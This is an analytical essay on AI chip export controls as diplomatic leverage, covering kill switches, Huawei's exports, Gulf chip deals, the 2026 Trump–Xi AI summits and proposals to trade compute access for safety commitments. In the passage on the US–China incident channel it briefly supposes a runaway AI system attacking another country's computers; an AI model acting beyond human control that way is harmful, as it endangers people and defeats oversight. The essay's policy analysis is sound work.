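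Chinese officials reacted to the idea before the technology was in place. Just two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, they voiced suspicion that the H20 could be tracked. Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases, so we can't tell how many sales were lost because of this suspicion. But the episode shows that a proposal alone can give a wary government a reason to refuse, and Foster's account suggests that the suspicion was not technically absurd.

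A narrower mechanism would damage trust less. An honest owner has little to fear from a location check, or from a lock that engages only if the chip leaves an approved country, but a switch that American officials could use during an unrelated dispute threatens every owner. Gomes proposes an international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's in nuclear energy. If such a body controlled the switch, recipients would be better protected against a sudden policy change in Washington. But Washington would have to give up its power to act alone, and nothing in its recent policy suggests that it wants to.

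### Sovereign compute

Some governments are trying to get "sovereign" compute, which no foreign power can switch off, although few could achieve this fully. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with graphics processors, and the United States and China together hosted nearly as many of these as the rest of the world combined. Gomes argues that for most other countries, downloading a published model and adapting it locally is one of the most realistic routes to AI of their own.

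Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) links this demand to unpredictable American policy, which it argues gives middle powers reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. It recommends that like-minded states diversify their infrastructure together.

Malaysia's government disowned its Huawei plan in 2025, but by September 2026 it was leaning towards the company's 910C chip for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, and that Malaysia had signed nothing.

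Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) says the project aims for greater control over national data, so fear of a cut-off may not be the main motive. Malaysia would still depend on a foreign supplier, and China has drafted its own controls on AI exports. But a country that buys from both the United States and China is harder for either to threaten. The change since 2025 suggests that the American warning against using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere in the world has become less effective.

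### Are chips a permanent chokepoint?

A supplier's leverage also depends on how long recipients will need its chips. Chatham House argues that advanced chips are becoming a temporary chokepoint, though policymakers treat them as a permanent one. High demand makes smuggling profitable, and more efficient algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. As smaller models spread, countries may also benefit more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite export controls. Chatham House accepts, however, that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

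The usual reply is that efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips, because a developer with ten times the compute can adopt the same algorithm and still train a much larger model. Spending so far supports this view. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

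American chips are also improving faster than Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates from the companies' plans that the best American chips, then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's chips to go from nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's to nine times as much. Together these figures imply that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

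Both sides can be right, because they have different buyers in mind. A government that wants a useful assistant in its own language can already manage with a published model and modest hardware, and this will get easier every year. A government that wants to train a leading model, or serve hundreds of millions of users, needs more chips each year and will probably have nowhere else to buy them before the end of the decade. The supplier will therefore lose leverage over less ambitious recipients first.

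### How much can Huawei export?

Huawei wants to replace American suppliers abroad but does not yet have enough chips. According to Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, the company was considering offering its chips in Latin America in June 2026. By September, demand in China had exceeded supply and Huawei had paused its global rollout, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

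Huawei has begun to export computing rather than chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have been able to rent Huawei's newest chips since 30 November. This lets Huawei keep its scarce hardware, but customers' access is no more secure than it would be with an American cloud, because Huawei can end the service just as quickly.

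The scale of Huawei's rental business is unclear. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked chip systems to more than 370 customers, but the company did not say how many were abroad. One of its own data centres, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of its limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

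Customers would also have to put up with weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that even Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

An outside option can help a recipient long before it could replace the supplier. In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips and to build the data centres within 12 months. Even if each chip matched the 910C, the order would have a TPP of about 24 million, equal to roughly 400 Blackwell Ultras. G42's approval in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 chips of that class. Yet Huawei's bid prompted American officials to seek a better offer for Egypt. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*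 reports that the State Department was trying to assemble one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi visited Cairo. Egypt had not confirmed a winner when MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* appeared.

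## Has compute access bought any AI safety commitment?

No published agreement commits a government to supply compute in return for an AI safety commitment, meaning a promise to limit, test or oversee AI systems because the systems themselves may cause harm. The most likely reason is that the United States has hardly ever asked for one. Chips have helped it secure other concessions, including the removal of Huawei equipment from G42's data centres, Emirati investment in American data centres, and a promise to monitor who uses the hardware.

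### Safety commitments and security conditions

Most chip deals include a promise of "trusted" or "responsible" AI, so their wording is a poor guide to whether they contain a safety commitment. A better test is whether a duty would still matter if the buyer were an American company in Texas with only American customers. There would be little point in making such a company track where its chips are, keep Huawei out of its buildings or turn away Chinese renters. These duties are security conditions, which exist to keep chips from a particular party. A duty to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon is a safety commitment, because the testing would matter as much in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

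Some duties serve both export control and AI safety. A company that protects its model weights keeps them from rival governments and from criminals who would strip out the safeguards. Customer checks can look for Chinese ownership or for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack, but only the second has much to do with AI safety.

### What the Gulf deals require

The best candidate for a trade of compute for safety is Microsoft's agreement with G42 in April 2024. Microsoft said the binding agreement behind its investment would ensure the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI", which sounds broader than security. But the duties that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described to Reuters a month later were mostly about who could use the technology. G42 would have to know its customers, and Chinese firms could not use the technology to train models. Microsoft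 could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. None of these public descriptions covers what G42 must do if one of its own models turns out to be dangerous.

In February 2025 the two companies also set up a foundation in Abu Dhabi to promote responsible AI. The foundation places no limits on G42, and neither company presented it as a condition for getting chips.

The later American texts are easier to classify. The May 2025 framework covered investment and protection against diversion. The monitoring system that G42 proposed in February 2026 was meant to detect barred users, and the July 2026 rule made G42's long-term access depend on American ownership. All three fail the Texas test. A possible exception is the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" attached to the November 2025 approvals. Washington has not published them, and they might include reports on safety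 incidents.

The monitoring system could also serve safety. Anyone who can see every workload in a cluster can see a very large training run, so Washington would only have to add a question about what tests the developer plans to do.

The United States has covered both compute and safety in at least one set of agreements. In October 2025 it signed technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea that promise cooperation on AI exports and between the three countries' AI testing institutes. A September memorandum with Britain has a similar passage on testing. But all three partners already had such institutes and could already buy American chips with few restrictions, so neither promise was made in exchange for the other.

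### What happened to the companies that signed at Seoul?

G42 made an AI safety commitment five weeks after the Microsoft deal, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risks from a model, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no government can enforce them.

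G42 badly wanted American approval at the time, so it may have signed partly to look like a responsible buyer. But Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and France's Mistral also signed, and they were not bargaining for export licences. No government publicly offered chips to companies that signed.

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same text. In January 2025 BIS put the company on the Entity List, on the grounds that its research was helping to modernise China's military.

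| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework published by the February 2025 deadline | American treatment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Signed | Yes | Approval for up to 35,000 GB300-class chips, then favoured status |
| Zhipu | Signed | No | Entity List |
| Humain | Founded a year later | Not applicable | The same approval as G42 in November 2025 |

These cases show that signing at Seoul was not enough to protect a company from American restrictions and was not necessary to get chips. They don't show whether Washington gave G42 any credit for signing, because nationality and military ties alone can explain all three outcomes. A fair test would compare two companies that Washington trusted equally, only one of which had made the commitment.

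Zhipu's missed deadline is also weak evidence that the listing made it abandon its promise. The listing came less than a month before frameworks were due, and Mistral, which could buy all the chips it wanted, also missed the deadline. The listing probably had little effect on how many chips Zhipu could get, because Chinese companies already needed licences for the best ones. But it left Zhipu with no American reward to lose by ignoring what it had signed.

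### Three summits on AI

The most serious talks about AI safety between a supplier and a recipient took place in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times.

The first meeting was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that they had discussed guardrails, but that competition between the two countries made it hard to agree on any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted something narrower, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

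Both sides then argued over what the dialogue should cover, but neither side's list of topics included chips. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) cites analysts who expected Beijing to ask about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Chinese officials. They also expected it to ask how Washington would control the release of future models and whether it would restrict Chinese models with published weights. Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the American list included joint monitoring of cyberattacks by AI systems and a proposal that labs in both countries "police themselves". Washington also wanted to complain about distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

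When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but did not say what would count as an incident. In its fact sheet, the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China still called it AI in its list of outcomes. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

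A channel like this is a modest safety commitment. It does not require anyone to test or limit a model, but it could help stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, especially if a runaway system in one country attacked computers in the other.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is thin evidence from a site that summarises financial news, and the article does not define the guardrails. Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said first that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and also that no major military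 operation would start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

The agreement also has a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China made that promise while American chip controls were in force, and BIS tightened them about two weeks later.

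### Did either government link chips to safety?

There is no public sign that the United States offered chips for any of these commitments or that China asked for them in return.

The evidence from May is the least clear. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called chip controls "not a major topic of discussion". A day later, Trump first denied that the subject had come up, then said it had and that "something could happen on that". Even if the leaders discussed the subject, neither government said chips were offered in exchange for the AI dialogue.

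The September accounts are clearer. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel as one item and trade as another, and never mentions chips. Neither does the passage on AI that Stan quotes from the American fact sheet. However, the trade item extends the results of the October 2025 talks in Kuala Lumpur, which included the American suspension of the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The summit therefore prolonged a truce over export controls as well as creating a safety channel. A negotiator could have seen the two as one package, but China was already giving something else for the truce by continuing to suspend its rare earth controls.

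Washington announced its rule restricting remote access on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and they still reached the understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

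In May, Bessent claimed a looser connection, arguing that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that the chip controls were partly responsible for that lead. This is plausible, since American models clearly worried Beijing. But on his account the controls worked as pressure, and the United States was not offering to lift them in return for good behaviour. China had also attended AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, before Mythos existed, and used them to object to the controls.

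Some Chinese observers want the two issues linked. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They don't speak for the government, but on their reading Washington would have to ease controls to prove its good faith, not to reward Chinese restraint.

### Proposals for trading compute for safety

Several researchers have designed the exchange that governments have avoided.

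Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the broadest version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify countries, not companies. Its inspectors would check whether each country's regulator enforced shared minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. The threat to exports would give a country a reason to join even if it had all the chips it needed. Similarly, a country that neglects airline safety can lose access to other countries' airports.

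Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes something closer to a direct bargain. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Both the name and the offer of technology in exchange for restraint recall Atoms for Peace.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) follows the nuclear institutions most closely. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI and check that countries supervise their developers. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar advanced chips from any country without a certified supervision system. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip an identity, then add random audits, and later security features inside the chips. Belfield argues that the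 chip trade is easier to control than the nuclear trade because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between 6 and 59 each.

For benefit sharing, which O'Keefe and Belfield both include, a supplier can offer rented computing, free use of a finished model, or money instead of shipping hardware. These would be more useful to most countries than a few thousand chips, and they are easier to withdraw.

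The simplest proposal would attach safety conditions to export licences. BIS already requires buyers to screen remote users, so it could also require them to report serious incidents, or to let an outside laboratory test any model above a certain size before release. The US government's AI testing centre is in the same department as BIS. These conditions would not need a treaty, but that also means a later administration could drop them quickly.

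| Proposal | What the recipient does | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Accepts certification of its national regulator | Export markets and possibly chips |
| O'Keefe | Regulates its own advanced AI and helps to share the benefits | Chips and cloud computing |
| Belfield | Accepts certification by an international AI agency | Advanced chips |
| Conditional licences | Tests models and reports incidents | Its licence |

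### Does paying in compute raise the risk?

A supplier that pays for restraint with chips gives the recipient more of what makes dangerous AI possible. The H200 licences show how much.

An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 75,000 chips, the reported limit for each approved Chinese company, would perform 10^25 operations in about four days. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The same chips would reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in about 39 days. The licence conditions that BIS announced in January 2026 mainly concern American supply and who uses the chips, and do not require buyers to test the models they train.

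Trading compute for safety tests lowers total risk only if the tests remove more risk than the added compute creates. As a rough example, suppose that a recipient has 10 units of compute, that risk rises in proportion to compute, and that the deal adds 10 units in exchange for tests that remove a fraction r of the risk from every unit. Total risk goes from 10 to 20(1 − r), so the tests have to remove more than half of the risk. If the supplier adds only 2.5 units, the tests have to remove more than 20%.

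The answer also depends on how much compute the recipient would get without the deal. If it would have got 5 of the 10 extra units elsewhere, the risk without a deal is 15, and the tests need to remove only a quarter of the risk. The objection is therefore weakest when the recipient could easily get compute elsewhere, but that is also when the supplier has the least leverage.

The assumption that risk rises in proportion to compute is crude, because the added risk depends on who uses the compute and how. Extra chips add very little risk if a ministry uses them to run a translation service, but might add a great deal at a laboratory already at the frontier. To protect itself, the supplier could keep the chips and offer either access to a finished model or rented compute in a data centre where it can see large training runs. The recipient could then lose access at any moment, and China in particular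 has shown little wish to depend on such an arrangement.

Countries with no advanced AI developers also give up little when they accept safety rules in exchange for compute, because the rules do not yet restrict anyone there. Their promise still has some value, since it could stop a reckless company from moving there to escape regulation elsewhere, but a supplier should offer less compute for it than for a change in what a leading laboratory does.

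### Can anyone check compliance?

Some safety promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for AI treaties and find that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Inspectors could plausibly detect training on that scale, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. In one method Belfield describes, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time, and the auditors would learn nothing about what it was computing.

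The threshold is hard to set. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. At the 40% rate above, a single H200 would reach 10^21 in about a month, so inspectors enforcing that threshold would have to track practically every chip. A threshold of 10^25 would be far easier to enforce, but it would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train by the same arithmetic. Trager and colleagues' threshold of 10^24 would have covered it. Better algorithms will keep lowering the compute that a capable model needs, and Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if such improvements were large enough or if developers could easily spread training across many sites.

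An inspector who detects a training run still doesn't know whether the resulting model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think tests can yet certify a model as safe. Changing the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill probably lacks that skill, but a model that passes may still be unable to do damage in practice.

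Governments offering compute access would do best to ask for commitments to procedures rather than outcomes. A recipient could promise to announce large training runs, give testers access, report incidents and keep weights secure. Outsiders can check most of these, and a breach is fairly clear. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the institutes judged the risks unacceptable. A recipient would give up much more under that arrangement, and it would be much harder to enforce against a government that wanted the model.

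### Would the supplier accept the same limits?

China set conditions for AI talks with the United States before any offer of chips. At the end of August 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that the United States had to show that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could begin. The account also demanded a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that officials often use the account to signal policy.

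Washington would struggle to meet that demand. When Belfield wrote, Biden's executive order still required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal reviews that Trump set up in June 2026 are voluntary and, according to Chen, the government had not published their criteria by September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' headline in November was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

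All the treaty-like proposals would bind the supplier, at least on paper. Trager and colleagues' certification would apply to any country that wanted to trade freely, and O'Keefe's members would have to regulate themselves first. Getting the United States to join would be difficult. A state that controls the chips can demand limits it does not accept itself, as the United States did with enrichment in its nuclear bargains. Recipients will probably see those limits as a way to keep them behind. They may still agree if they want the chips enough, but they will have less reason to keep the promise once the chips arrive.

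China's position is also less settled than the post implies. Chen reports that in early September it signed principles, promoted by the United States at a G20 meeting, that discourage AI-specific regulation. According to SCSP, its foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" the proposal by some American AI leaders to slow development. Trading chips for strict limits would require both governments to want the limits, and in 2026 neither seemed to want them much.

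### Should the supplier keep its chips for a safety deal?

Critics of the H200 decision can argue that Washington gave up leverage too early. It licensed the chips in January 2026 without publicly asking Beijing for anything, months before the AI dialogue started. If Washington ever wants China to accept outside testing, it will have one fewer thing to offer.

Defenders of the decision can reasonably point out that Beijing was rationing the H200 by then, so offering it would have won little from the Chinese government. Washington can also still offer the Blackwell generation, although Congress may rule that out. And a chip held back for bargaining loses value each year as Chinese hardware and published models improve, so a supplier that waits for the perfect safety agreement may end up with nothing the other side wants.

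The strongest reason to wait before offering chips for safety commitments is that China has so far made such commitments without receiving any. It has accepted human control of nuclear decisions, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, human involvement in major military operations. These commitments also protect China. If Washington started offering chips for them, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next one until it got an offer, which is the blackmail that Baldwin warned about. Linking chips to safety could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is a tool of competition.

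That argument applies only to promises China would make anyway. Letting foreign experts test a model before release, or stopping a training run after an alarming finding, would delay a Chinese developer and expose some of its secrets, and shared interest has not produced either commitment. If access to chips can secure a safety commitment from China, it would probably be one of these. The supplier would do better to rent out compute in stages than to ship hardware at the start, because it could then cut off access if the testing stopped. China would want a matching right to test American models, and nothing in the published record suggests Washington is ready to grant it.
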